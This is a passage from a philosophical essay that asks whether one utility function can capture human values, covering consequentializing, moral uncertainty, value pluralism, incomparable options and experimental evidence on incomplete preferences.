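| 100, 80, 60 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 100, 80 | 60 |

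When 120 is available, 100 is right and 80 is wrong. Dominance then implies that 80 is wrong whenever 100 is available. But when 60 replaces 120, the threshold falls and 80 becomes right. No single ranking can produce both sets of verdicts. Brown notes that Schefflerian utilitarianism, which settled the case of the opioid tablets, also violates dominance.

Brown thinks his result helps consequentialism, because it shows that the theory has content and could be false. But the result also counts against the claim that consequentialism and expected utility are enough to describe the variety of human values. Ordinary morality includes loyalty to one's own promises, absolute rules and the idea of doing enough, and a person who accepts any of these may give moral verdicts that no single neutral ranking can reproduce.

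### Relative and incomplete rankings

One reply is to allow agent-relative rankings like Abe's. Brown compares this to a race, where two runners share the goal of winning but each achieves it by a different result. Similarly, everyone might maximize one thing, "respecting rights", with each person doing so by respecting rights themselves. The ranking would then cover pairs of a world and a person. But Abe never has to choose between a world considered from his own position and a world considered from Bert's, so the verdicts don't determine how those pairs rank against each other. Many rankings therefore fit equally well, and Brown concludes that there is no longer a single thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximize.

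This drawback matters less for Miller's question, which is about one person's values at a time. Dreier (1993) even argues in *Structures of normative theories* that the contrast between agent-neutral and agent-centered theories is more important than that between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

But people also judge what others do. Suppose a woman's child is in the sea with a small group of people, and a rescuer can save either that group or a somewhat larger one. She will naturally prefer that he save her child's group, but she may still judge that he ought to save the larger one. Her ranking of the outcomes then doesn't match her view of what he should do, so an observer needs at least two rankings to represent both her wishes and her moral judgments.

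A consequentialist can accommodate satisficing by letting the value of a world depend on the alternatives, as the value of Sen's apple depended on how many were left. The world with 100 units is then better than the world with 80 when the third option has 120, but not when it has 60. Brown objects that many rankings will again fit the same verdicts. The change also makes prediction harder, because how someone ranked two worlds in one choice no longer shows how they will rank them in the next. An observer who knows the 0.8 rule can still predict the next ranking, but can do so from the rule alone.

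Brown also considers incomplete rankings, in which, for some pairs of worlds, neither is at least as good as the other. If an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, the man with two promises can again find that everything he might do is wrong. Brown thinks this standard is too strict. He imagines promising to show a visitor one of Britain's most impressive sights, second to none, and taking them to Salisbury Cathedral. If Stonehenge is not more impressive than the cathedral, he has kept his promise, even if the cathedral isn't at least as impressive as Stonehenge. By the same reasoning, an option is among the best if no alternative is better, and a consequentialist has to permit it. Any choice among finitely many options then includes a permissible one, so dilemmas are again impossible.

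This more lenient rule does allow satisficing. The ranking can place one world below another only when the first has less than 80 percent of the second's wellbeing, and leave all other pairs unranked. But then the verdicts are the same whether two worlds are equally good or can't be compared. If the consequentialist insists that only one ranking fits, then no two different worlds are ever equally good. Giving up completeness also means giving up expected utility theory, as with the lexical ban on breaking promises.

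Suikkanen (2020), in *Consequentializing moral dilemmas*, finds at least five ways to build a version of consequentialism that matches a theory with dilemmas. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that every option is worse than some alternative and therefore wrong. A person with such a ranking would be in the same position as the man with the three coats. Dreier prefers to say that any theory with dilemmas is implausible. That is a reasonable view about which moral theory is true, but it doesn't help the sufficiency claim. If people do judge that every option in some situation is wrong, a description of their values has to include that judgment even if it is implausible.

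### Equal verdicts and equal explanations

If one of these repairs works for each kind of case, the resulting ranking would reproduce people's verdicts, but it might not explain them.

Dreier denies that there is anything more to explain. He uses the example of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that equality can help to make an act right without making its outcome good. Dreier compares him with someone who agrees with Rawls about which acts are right, and why equality matters to their rightness, but calls equality a good feature of outcomes. Dreier thinks the two would soon realize that they disagree only about words. In his view, people's ordinary idea of a good outcome has too little content of its own to be separated from their idea of what to choose.

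Dreier is convincing about Rawls, but his argument doesn't generalize easily. Schroeder answers it with a theory considered by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which people should maximize the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in amounts, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss, whereas the ban only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who accepts both therefore has a good reason to call happiness "good" and to use a different word for the ban.

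A single ranking can hide the difference between acting wrongly and producing a worse result. Schroeder imagines a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many deontologists would say that she acted wrongly but produced a better result than if she had respected those wishes. A man who gives slightly too little to charity also acts wrongly, but his act has a worse result too. A consequentialized ranking may put both acts just below the line between right and wrong, so that they look alike. This is very close to Miller's complaint that utility theory makes a taste for jelly beans look like a religious taboo.

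Inferring people's reasons from matching verdicts has a more general problem. If we can consequentialize a Kantian theory, we can also "Kantianize" utilitarianism by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure over pain. With a similar assumption about God's will, we can turn either theory into a religious one. If matching verdicts showed that everyone is really a consequentialist, they would also show that everyone is really a Kantian and obeying God. Dreier accepts that the translation works in both directions. But then it can't show that consequentialism has a special place in describing human values.

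The philosopher Paul Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, argues that the consequentialist versions of some theories don't even reach the same verdicts as the originals. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee only because it suits him. An honest customer, by contrast, pays because she owes the money. Both do the right thing, but Hurley argues that on Aristotle's view, and on a plausible reading of Kant's, only the honest customer *acts rightly*, because acting rightly depends on one's reasons. A ranking of outcomes that ignores reasons misses this verdict. The ranking could include reasons by counting as best an outcome in which someone does the right thing for the right reasons, but Hurley thinks this only restates the original theory.

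The second half of that argument is open to dispute. Someone who counts the whole world as the outcome can include motives in it, and the result could still be consequentialist by Brown's purely formal definition. But the gangster and the customer, like the two men who avoid pork, will behave differently in new situations. Hurley points out that the gangster, unlike the honest customer, may walk off without paying if he learns that the surveillance camera is broken, and will keep any extra change.

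Muñoz directs his objection at earnest consequentializers. He argues that the idea that one may always bring about the best outcome seems compelling only to someone who thinks of an act as nothing more than a way of producing an outcome. Suppose a supervillain can make people vanish at will. In one case, he saves five people by making a sixth vanish. In the other, all six are about to vanish anyway, and he saves five and lets the sixth vanish. The later effects are the same. If acts differ only in what they produce, he has done the same thing both times, so killing can't be worse than letting die. A consequentializer who counts the killing as worse admits that there is more to an act than its results. Muñoz then asks why the victim's rights couldn't make an act wrong even when its outcome is the best available.

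Earnest consequentializers can answer part of this. They can say that a person deserves respect, that this gives the agent a duty to prefer not to kill them, and that this preference makes the killing wrong. The ranking would then be one step in an explanation that begins with the victim. Their opponents, going back to the philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross, reverse the last two steps and hold that people should prefer not to break a promise because breaking it is wrong.

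Philosophers dispute which order of explanation is correct for morality itself. Which order describes people is a psychological question, and experiments on moral judgment bear on it. A Muslim who refuses pork might do so because he prefers a world in which he hasn't eaten it, or he might prefer that world because eating pork is forbidden. He would probably say he refuses because it is forbidden. A ranking of outcomes can't show which explanation is right, because the same ranking fits both.

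### Divided between moral theories

Consequentializing turns one moral theory into a ranking, but many people are drawn to several theories and certain of none. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill and two other philosophers, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, propose to treat doubt about morality much as expected utility theory treats doubt about the weather. The *choiceworthiness* of an option, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons that the theory gives for choosing it. When the theories allow the necessary comparisons, a person should choose the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*,

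EC(A) = p₁c₁(A) + p₂c₂(A) + … + pₙcₙ(A)

where pᵢ is the person's confidence in theory i and cᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to that theory. The proposal is about what people ought to do, but a defender of the sufficiency claim could borrow the formula to represent a divided mind with one function.

Suppose a nurse is 60 percent confident in utilitarianism and 40 percent confident in a theory that puts duties first. She has promised to help a friend move, but then a clinic asks her to cover a shift. If keeping the promise is worth 0 on both theories, and breaking it is worth +10 on the utilitarian theory and −20 on the duty theory, then the expected choiceworthiness of breaking it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. This is less than 0, so she should keep the promise, even though the theory she finds more likely favors breaking it.

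This answer depends on measuring both theories on a common scale. If we halve the duty theory's numbers, −20 becomes −10, the total becomes 6 − 4 = +2, and she should break the promise. But halving them doesn't change what the duty theory itself recommends. The same problem arises when we add two people's utilities.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest adjusting theories that lack a common scale so that their values have the same *variance*, a measure of how spread out they are. If we measure the variance over the nurse's two options alone, each theory's preference counts for the same amount, and utilitarianism wins by 60 to 40. But then the less likely theory can never win a choice between two options, however wrong one of them is according to that theory.

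Absolute prohibitions cause more trouble. If the duty theory counts breaking a promise as infinitely bad, the expected choiceworthiness of breaking one is minus infinity, even if the nurse thinks the theory has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true. A moral view she barely believes would then determine her decisions, which philosophers call *fanaticism*. If she gives the prohibition a large finite weight instead, it is no longer absolute. The lexical ban on breaking promises led to the same choice between using infinite weights and misrepresenting the rule.

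The *moral parliament*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 and developed with Ord, avoids both difficulties. The nurse imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, here 60 utilitarians and 40 defenders of duty. The delegates bargain and then vote. Suppose they also have to decide how much of her salary to give to charity. The utilitarians may care more about the donation, and the defenders of duty more about the promise, so they can agree that she will give generously and keep her word. Each delegate uses only their own theory to compare the two issues, so the parliament doesn't need a common scale. A theory with one seat in a hundred can't decide the result alone, even if it contains an absolute prohibition.

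With ordinary majority voting, the 60 utilitarians could ignore everyone else. Bostrom therefore has the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Others have suggested different bargaining rules, which can produce different decisions, and nobody has shown that one set of rules is correct.

The result can also depend on what else is on the agenda. If the donation were not up for discussion, the utilitarians would have nothing to gain by giving way, and the nurse might break the same promise. A ranking of only "keep the promise" and "break the promise" could not reproduce both decisions. To predict what she will do, an observer would have to know which moral theories she takes seriously, how confident she is in each, and what else she is deciding at the time.

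## The philosophical case for several basic values

The nurse is torn because she is unsure which moral theory is true. Value pluralists think people can be torn without this uncertainty, because several things matter for their own sake and don't derive from a deeper value. If they are right, Miller has the start of an argument, but he needs more than a long list of values, because a consequentialist can accept such a list too.

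### Ross's duties and Berlin's liberties

The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the best-known list in 1930. He thought people have duties to keep promises, repair the wrongs they have done, return favors, distribute benefits justly, help others, improve themselves and avoid doing harm. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning it binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains that, on Ross's view, these duties share no feature that makes them all duties.

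Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for lunch and comes across a car crash on the way. He should stop and help. But Ross held that the promise still counts, so the man will feel some compunction and ought to make it up to his friend. A consequentializer could build a ranking of outcomes that matches both verdicts. Ross would still say the promise mattered because the man had made it, while a utilitarian would say it mattered because broken promises tend to make people unhappy.

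Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, made a similar point about politics. Suppose a country closes its private schools so that children start life more equal. A supporter may think the change is well worth it, but Berlin would insist that parents have lost some liberty, and that calling the gain in equality a "truer" liberty only hides the loss. He thought every society faces such conflicts and that no formula can settle them. The first claim is very plausible, but it doesn't establish the second. A supporter who would close the schools for a large gain in equality, but not for a small one, is trading one value against the other, much as the working mother traded Sundays against pay.

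### One final good

The utilitarians John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick held that happiness is the only thing good in itself. Mill knew that people want money, music and virtue for their own sake. He answered that they first wanted these things as means to happiness and came to find happiness in having them, so that a miser's money is now part of his happiness. Sidgwick argued that common sense praises knowledge and virtue roughly to the extent that they make people happy. He added that anyone who gives up happiness as the common end needs another way to decide how much of each good to pursue.

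Ross replied by comparing two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones. If the first is better, pleasure isn't the only good. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (Heathwood, 2015) describes how a monist can explain away the intuition that the first is better. People often mistake a reliable means for an end. For example, if learning nearly always brings pleasure, they may come to think that knowledge is good in itself. Heathwood warns that such explanations could discredit every intuition about value, presumably including the monist's own intuition that pleasure is good.

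This monist reply may save the claim that only happiness *is* good, but it fails as an answer to Miller's question because it implies that people value other things as well. Someone who mistakenly values knowledge for its own sake still values it for its own sake.

Monists also object that a pluralist's list of basic goods is arbitrary. If the list is accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and close relationships, they ask why it includes these five. Any feature that explained their inclusion would seem to be the one thing that makes them all good, which would make the pluralist a monist. Heathwood points out that we can equally ask the monist why happiness is the only item on the list.

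Mill complicated the idea of a single good by ranking some pleasures "higher" than others, so that no quantity of the lower kind could outweigh them. A theory with a single value can account for this by assuming that lower pleasures have diminishing returns. Suppose the first donut at a sitting is worth 1 and each further donut is worth half as much as the one before. The total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, never exceeds 2, so a concert worth 3 is worth more than any number of donuts. The philosopher James Griffin objected that a person might prefer the concert even if the donuts never lost value.

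Choices under risk could show which account fits a particular person. If each extra donut is worth less to her than the last, she should accept any chance below one in three of missing the concert in exchange for her first donut, because the concert is worth three times as much to her as that donut. If no number of donuts could make up for missing the concert, even if each one kept its full value, she may refuse even a tiny chance of missing it, and her preferences then violate continuity. Only the second case is a problem for expected utility theory.

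### Regret after the right choice

Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker based a case for pluralism on what people feel when they have chosen correctly. Williams discussed Agamemnon, the king in Aeschylus's play who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. On Williams's reading, Agamemnon would have done something wrong and regretted it whatever he chose. Critics have objected that such a conflict can't arise. According to Fives (2024), Williams blamed that objection on mistaken assumptions characteristic of modern moral philosophy.

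Williams contrasted moral conflicts with conflicts of belief. If a traveler believes both that her train leaves at noon and that it leaves at one, at least one belief is false, and once she has checked the timetable she can drop it without losing anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he thought that rational people must regard conflicts of belief as ultimately eliminable but need not regard ethical conflicts that way.

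Stocker's example is a choice between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy. Even if the beach would make for the better day, it can't supply the understanding that the discussion would have brought, so it is reasonable to feel some regret at missing the discussion. Heathwood contrasts this with choosing a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one. It would be senseless to regret passing up the medium one, because the large one contains everything in it. If there were only one value, the argument goes, it would be just as senseless to regret passing up the lesser option in any choice.

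The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who believes in several basic goods himself, thinks this argument for them fails. Suppose pleasure is the only good, and you can give five units of it to Ann or ten to Ben. You rightly choose Ben, but you can still regret that Ann got nothing. Hurka (1996) concludes that regret requires only a different *instance* of a good, such as another person's pleasure, and not a different kind of good. He derives this from a more general view about attitudes, which McIntyre (1996) quotes as "more for the greater good, but still some for the lesser good." On this view, you should be glad about Ben's pleasure and somewhat less sorry that Ann got none.

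Hooker (1996) explains why this does not apply to the milkshakes. In what Hurka calls an inclusion case, the better option contains the worse one, so there is nothing to regret. The milkshakes are not an inclusion case, because Ben's pleasure doesn't contain Ann's. A commentary in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service gives a more serious example, in which Harold can save either five children or two others from a burning house. He saves the five, but a theory that implied he should be perfectly pleased would be strange.

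Stocker (1996) agrees that regret is rational in such cases but says that Hurka has assumed several values without saying so. Stocker would not regret seeing the film *Fargo* at a theater on 68th Street instead of 83rd Street if the pleasure were exactly the same. Choosing between people is different because it matters morally who gets the pleasure. Stocker adds that a theorist can make any theory look monistic by naming a single good and hiding the differences in the rule that leads from goods to right acts. For example, the theorist could say that only benefits matter, but that a benefit to one's own child counts for more.

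Hurka answers that a theory is monistic if it gives one explanation of why every good thing is good. Ann's pleasure and Ben's pleasure are both good because they are pleasures, so the theory has one value. If we also care about how pleasure is distributed, we can add equality as a second good without making each person's pleasure a separate kind of good. This seems right, if incomplete, and it means regret alone can't prove there are several kinds of good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a strict monist can explain only regret about Ann, not the sense that something of *moral* importance has been lost. But the encyclopedia allows that people may confuse the two feelings.

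Regret is still hard to describe with a single number for each option. If Ben's pleasure has a utility of 10 and Ann's has 5, and a large milkshake has 10 and a medium one has 5, a person will choose the option with the higher number in both cases, but only choosing Ben's pleasure over Ann's leaves anything to regret. To predict the regret, and any apology or gift to Ann that follows, an observer has to know what the options contain. That information could be about kinds of value or only about whose pleasure is at stake.

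### Consequentialists with several goods

Pluralism about goods rules out hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself, but not consequentialism. In 1903, G. E. Moore held that an act is right if it produces the most good, and that the greatest goods are personal affection and the appreciation of beauty. He also held that all good things share one property, goodness, in varying amounts. His several goods therefore fall on one scale, which is all the sufficiency claim requires.

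Moore thought that a whole can be worth much more or less than the sum of its parts. For example, unseen beauty and bare consciousness may each be worth little, but the conscious enjoyment of beauty is worth a great deal. The product term in the multi-attribute formula can represent this, since it contributes value only when both parts are present.

Peter Railton defended a more recent version in 1984, with goods that included happiness, knowledge, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty. He also argued that a good consequentialist need not calculate all the time. A husband may visit his unhappy wife out of love, without first asking whether donating the fare would do more good, as long as he would change his way of life if he came to think it morally indefensible.

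Pluralists might reply that such different goods can't share a scale. Williams unexpectedly helps the consequentialist answer them. He called it baseless to assume that people can rationally weigh two considerations only by means of a third that measures both. For example, a town council can weigh a bridge's beauty against its cost without turning beauty into money. If the council's preferences among all such options, including risky ones, obey the four axioms, a utility function represents them whether or not beauty and money share any deeper value. Pluralism alone doesn't settle whether people can always make these comparisons.

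A dispute among effective altruists shows that recognizing more basic values need not change the theory much. In *Should Effective Altruists be Valuists instead of utilitarians?*, Greenberg and Ace argue that many members of the movement misdescribe their own values. These members say that only the total of happiness minus suffering matters. Greenberg and Ace think that such people also intrinsically value truth, their own happiness and the people they love, and that denying this can lead to burnout. They recommend instead *Valuism*, Greenberg's philosophy of life, in which people acknowledge all their intrinsic values and balance them.

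In one test, Greenberg and Ace ask whether you would let a loved one suffer terribly for a 1 percent chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. A strict utilitarian should accept, because this spares 0.01 × 101 = 1.01 people in expectation while making one person suffer. They expect that hardly anyone will feel this is a good trade. They concede that they can't prove nobody values only total happiness. They rely on test cases like this one and on the argument that human brains aren't built to value only one thing, since evolution would have weeded out purely utilitarian minds.

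A comment under the post asks how many effective altruists fit the description and how anyone could know. Surveys of the movement don't show this, because respondents were asked which moral theory they favored, not what else they cared about. Some effective altruists may also accept that they value many things but believe that morality requires them to prioritize one. Greenberg and Ace agree that this makes sense for anyone who believes in objective moral truth, but say that many effective altruists do not.

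Another objection is that "utility" has a broader meaning in decision theory. This does not refute Greenberg and Ace, who use the word to mean happiness minus suffering, but it does limit what they have shown. They complain that people who neglect their other values produce less total value by their own standards. In saying so, they assume that a person's values add up to a total, as they do in a multi-attribute utility function. If Greenberg and Ace are right, hedonism describes effective altruists poorly, but a utility function with more terms might describe them well.

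### Wanting something and judging the want worthy

The philosopher Charles Taylor objected to treating all values as wants of different strengths. He argued that people evaluate their own desires in two ways. A man may skip dessert because he would rather swim after lunch and can't do both. He may also decide not to humiliate a rival because the wish to do so is petty. In the second case, he rejects the desire itself as unworthy of him, whether or not it conflicts with his other desires. Taylor called this kind of judgment *strong evaluation* and thought that utilitarians leave it out.

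Mill explained people's reluctance to sink to lower pleasures partly by a sense of dignity, which he regarded as part of their happiness. An economist can similarly assign a low utility to "humiliating a rival out of spite." This reproduces the man's choice but leaves out why the utility is low, which for Taylor is the important part.

Pettit (2023), in *A Morality Fit for Humans*, draws a plainer distinction between valuing and desiring. For Pettit, to value something is to desire it reliably enough to commit to acting on that desire when temptations arise. A man who values losing weight may still want a slice of cake more in the moment, and if he eats it, he has failed by his own standard. An observer who infers his utilities from that choice alone will wrongly conclude that he values the cake more than losing weight. Knowing about his commitment also helps predict his behavior. He may,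 for example, ask his wife to stop buying cakes, which would be odd if he simply preferred them.

### Loving, respecting and using

Elizabeth Anderson's argument in her 1993 book is more damaging to consequentialism. She holds that people should value different goods in different ways, not just to different degrees. For example, people use a ladder, respect a colleague and love a child. A ladder's owner will happily exchange it for a better one, but a parent would not exchange a daughter for a more talented girl, and would think that anyone who offered the exchange misunderstood what it is to love a child.

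Anderson says that parents don't direct their love at an "aggregate child collective." If they did, they could sacrifice one child whenever that produced a larger total benefit for the others. She thinks a person can choose rationally between conflicting goods by giving each its due, without first ranking them on a common scale. The philosopher Christine Swanton adds that a monist, who recognizes only one basic value, can explain different responses only by different degrees of that value, but respect isn't a weaker form of love, nor is love a very strong form of use.

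Philip Pettit's earlier distinction between promoting and honoring a value clarifies the challenge to consequentialism. Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, while honoring it means acting in accordance with it oneself, even if that leaves less of it in the world. Suppose a newspaper editor could print one false story that would frighten ten rival papers into checking their facts. She would print it to promote honesty, but honoring honesty would mean refusing. Adding honesty to Moore's list of goods wouldn't justify refusing, because Moore would still tell her to produce as much of each good as she can. Anderson's argument therefore goes further than the argument from a plurality of goods.

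Pettit is nevertheless a consequentialist, and his reply is probably the best one. He agrees that people care about several things for their own sake, and that a man who loves Mary values *her* welfare, not the welfare of whomever he happens to love. He also thinks that some goods exist only if people act from the right motive. Someone who helps you move house in the hope of a favor gives you help but not friendship, so the obvious way to promote friendship is to be a friend. In his view, consequentialism is still the standard of right action, but people can meet that standard without thinking about it when they act.

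He compares this to a guard who reads a book beside a door. The guard still controls who comes in, as long as any intruder would make a noise and the guard is ready to respond. Similarly, a friend can help without calculating and stop to think only when something seems wrong. For example, you would agree to help a friend move apartments but start asking questions if he wanted help moving a body.

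This works well in ordinary life, where loyal friends usually produce more friendship than calculating ones. It works less well when staying loyal to a friend would mean less friendship overall. Suppose a woman could drop an old friend and use the free evenings to run a club where a dozen lonely people would make friends. Pettit says such indirect methods are less certain to succeed and rarely conflict with friendship anyway. But if the club were sure to succeed and she couldn't do both, a theory based on promoting friendship would require her to drop the friend, unless some other good outweighed the gain. Many people would refuse. A ranking that gives special weight to her own friend could match the refusal, as Abe's ranking matched his view of promises, but Pettit rejects that solution because he thinks only neutral values can determine what is morally right.

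Even when the woman's behavior agrees with Pettit's standard, the standard doesn't explain it. She visits her friend because her friend is ill. On Pettit's own account that is her motive, and a visit made to increase the amount of friendship in the world would not be an act of friendship.

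## Whether people can always compare their options

A woman who refuses to drop an old friend for the sake of a club has made up her mind. But in other choices people prefer neither option, and the completeness axiom allows that only if they are indifferent between the two.

Suppose a violinist has offers from an orchestra and a law firm. She knows the pay and the hours, and she doesn't prefer either job. She isn't indifferent between them either, because she remains just as torn when the law firm adds $500 a year to its offer. She prefers the better-paid law job to the original one, so if she had been indifferent between the original law job and the orchestra, she should now choose law. In the same way, someone who doesn't mind whether she has tea or coffee will take the coffee if it comes with a free biscuit.

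Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. She prefers the law job with the raise (L+) to the law job without it (L). If she thought L and the orchestra (O) were equally good, she would think L+ was better than O, but she doesn't. So in her eyes L and O are not equally good, although neither is better. Two options related in this way are *incomparable*.

The argument also applies to more serious choices. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses it on the case of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. If the student learned that he would be slightly more useful as a soldier than he had thought, he would probably still have no preference.

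### Four readings of the violinist

The philosopher Joseph Raz accepts the argument. He thinks that neither job is better, that they aren't equally good, and that there is no more to say about how they compare.

Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls *parity*. She starts with a law job so badly paid that the orchestra is clearly better, and imagines raising the salary by $500 at a time until it reaches the real offer. She finds it implausible that one such raise could make two comparable jobs incomparable. The real offer must then still be comparable with the orchestra, and since none of the usual three relations holds between them, some other relation must. Luke Elson objects that this looks like the old puzzle about heaps. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet heaps exist, so an argument made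 of harmless-looking steps can still go wrong.

John Broome uses the same puzzle to argue that "better" is vague, as "tall" is. Just as no exact height separates tall people from the rest, no exact salary makes the law job better than the orchestra. Over some range of salaries it is indeterminate which job is better, and a $500 raise leaves the offer within that range.

The last possibility is that one job really is better for the violinist and she can't tell which. Similarly, if you lift two suitcases of slightly different weights, one in each hand, you may not be able to tell which is heavier, even after packing another pair of socks in the left one.

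Uncertainty about how each job would turn out doesn't explain why the $500 raise fails to settle her choice. Under expected utility theory, she would average the utilities of each job's possible outcomes. Either one job would have a higher average, and she would already prefer it, or the averages would be equal, and the raise would make her prefer the job that offered it. For ignorance to explain her indecision, she would have to be unsure of the averages themselves, which means being unsure what she prefers.

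Wang rejects this reading, arguing that the choice would remain hard even if Sartre's student could foresee exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. Wang reports that most philosophers who work on such choices agree. A defender of the ignorance view can answer that the student might know all these facts and still not know how much each matters to him. That answer is coherent, but it implies that the student has a utility function that neither he nor anyone observing him can discover.

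The first two readings have much the same implication for Miller's question. A violinist who thinks the jobs are on a par neither prefers one job nor is indifferent between them, so she violates completeness just as she would on Raz's view. Vagueness probably has the same result, since if it is indeterminate which job is better, she has no settled ranking for a utility function to represent. Only the ignorance reading gives her a single complete ranking.

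### Different values and incomparable options

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues against attempts to give AI systems a fixed formal statement of human values. One of its arguments starts from Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Spizzirri infers directly from this that no single order of all possible states exists, so no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

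But "incommensurable" can mean either that no common unit measures two values or that a person can't rank two options. Only the second violates completeness. Wang gives the example of a shopper comparing three apples and four oranges with one apple and seven oranges. She may be indifferent between the two bundles or unable to rank them. Which is true depends on her preferences, since apples and oranges differ in kind either way.

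Spizzirri adds that there are no correct weights for values like these. But a utility function can describe the town council's choice of bridge using the weights the council actually gives to beauty and cost, even if they are arbitrary. To show that no utility function describes the council, Spizzirri would need to show that its members leave some pairs of options unranked. Experiments can test whether people do this, and how often.

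### Urns with known and unknown odds

Ordinary choice experiments can't show whether people can compare their options, because people who have to choose always pick something. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, avoided this problem with what amounts to a small-improvement test. Students chose between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if they drew their own color. A colleague had filled urn B in secret, so nobody knew its mix. The students knew the mix in urn A, which went from 100 winning balls to none in steps of five over 21 rounds. In each round they could also say that they were indifferent, and a fair random device then picked the urn.

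A student with complete preferences should say they are indifferent between the urns at most once. If urn A is exactly as good as urn B when A has 45 winning balls, then A is better with 50 and worse with 40. Cettolin and Riedl analyzed the answers of 35 students, after leaving out 20 who had made plainly bad choices such as passing up a certain win. Of the students they analyzed, 48 percent said at least twice that they were indifferent.

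Carelessness or a general inability to notice small differences might produce the same pattern, so Cettolin and Riedl repeated the test with a guaranteed €7.50 in place of urn B. 90 percent then gave the answer at most once, so people could detect a five-ball improvement when they knew what they were comparing it with.

A person with complete preferences who dislikes unknown odds could also want a coin to decide between the urns. The overall chance of winning is then the average of a known chance and an unknown one, so it varies over only half as wide a range as the unknown chance alone. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate this motive from incomplete preferences. Among the participants who showed the puzzling pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked to randomize,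 while the rest fitted both descriptions. Since roughly half of all participants had shown the pattern, the clear cases of incompleteness were about a quarter of all participants.

Even these cases provide little evidence about values. In the basic version, both urns paid the same €15, and everyone wanted it. The students lacked a settled estimate of the odds. That is a problem for Savage's version of expected utility theory, which needs one probability for each event, but it doesn't affect the claim that one utility function can represent what a person cares about.

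### Letting people say they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, come closer to that claim because they tried to separate unclear beliefs from unclear tastes. They asked 639 Americans online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say they didn't know how to rank them.

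The payment scheme was meant to encourage participants to answer "don't know" honestly. Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from their rankings, ignoring every "don't know", then paid them according to what the estimate implied about gambles they had never been asked to compare. Participants therefore had a reason to rank the options when they had a preference and to answer "don't know" when a guess might distort the estimate.

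Thirty-nine percent of participants said "don't know" at least once, but on average they did so for only 3.3 pairs out of 50. "Don't know" accounted for about 3 percent of the answers across all comparisons.

Several checks suggest that people who said "don't know" didn't mean they were indifferent. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93 percent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. People tended to call gambles equal when the payoffs were close together, and to say "don't know" when they were far apart. In another test, with 200 new participants, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs. When both gambles contained the same hidden amount, 3 percent said they didn't know, compared with 36 percent when the hidden amounts could differ.

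Unclear beliefs explained little of this indecision. Of the participants who were sure how likely a verb was, 36 percent said "don't know" at least once, compared with 43 percent of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, 37 percent did so. These people seem to have lacked a settled view of how much risk they wanted to take, which is part of what a utility function represents.

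Nielsen and Rigotti also made the same people choose in a separate set of questions. In 14 percent of the pairs that a person had clearly ranked, they now picked the gamble they had ranked lower. If every such reversal reveals a hidden gap in someone's preferences, 98 percent of participants had incomplete preferences. But a single reversal puts a person in that group, and anyone may slip once in 50 questions. Better evidence is that reversals were most common on the pairs that other people said they couldn't rank, with correlations of 0.80 and above. Some pairs are evidently hard for nearly everyone, which is consistent with both incomplete preferences and the suitcase example.

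Later studies haven't settled which it is. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, worked out which choices under uncertainty a person with complete preferences of almost any shape could make. They found that many of the choices that violated subjective expected utility theory fell outside even this broad set. They attribute deliberate randomizing to a mixture of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. *Ranges of Randomization* reports that a liking for randomizing is widespread, which would explain much of the same behavior without incomplete preferences. By contrast, Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, finds that under 15 percent of observations fit a strict preference for randomizing, and about 75 percent fit a model in which choice is noisy.

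The evidence is also mixed for choices without risk. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), people chose among headsets, and some could pay a small fee to put off the decision until the end of the session. About 35 percent of them did so at least once, and for most who deferred, incomplete preferences explained their behavior better than ordinary utility maximization did. By contrast, in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou 2021), 138 people chose as many gift cards as they liked from each of 50 menus, and 72 percent of them maximized a utility function, usually one with several ties, once up to 15 of their 50 choices were discarded. That standard is lenient, but simulated people choosing at random always needed at least 25 choices discarded. Participants couldn't report that they were unable to compare two items, so some of the apparent ties may have been pairs they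 couldn't compare.

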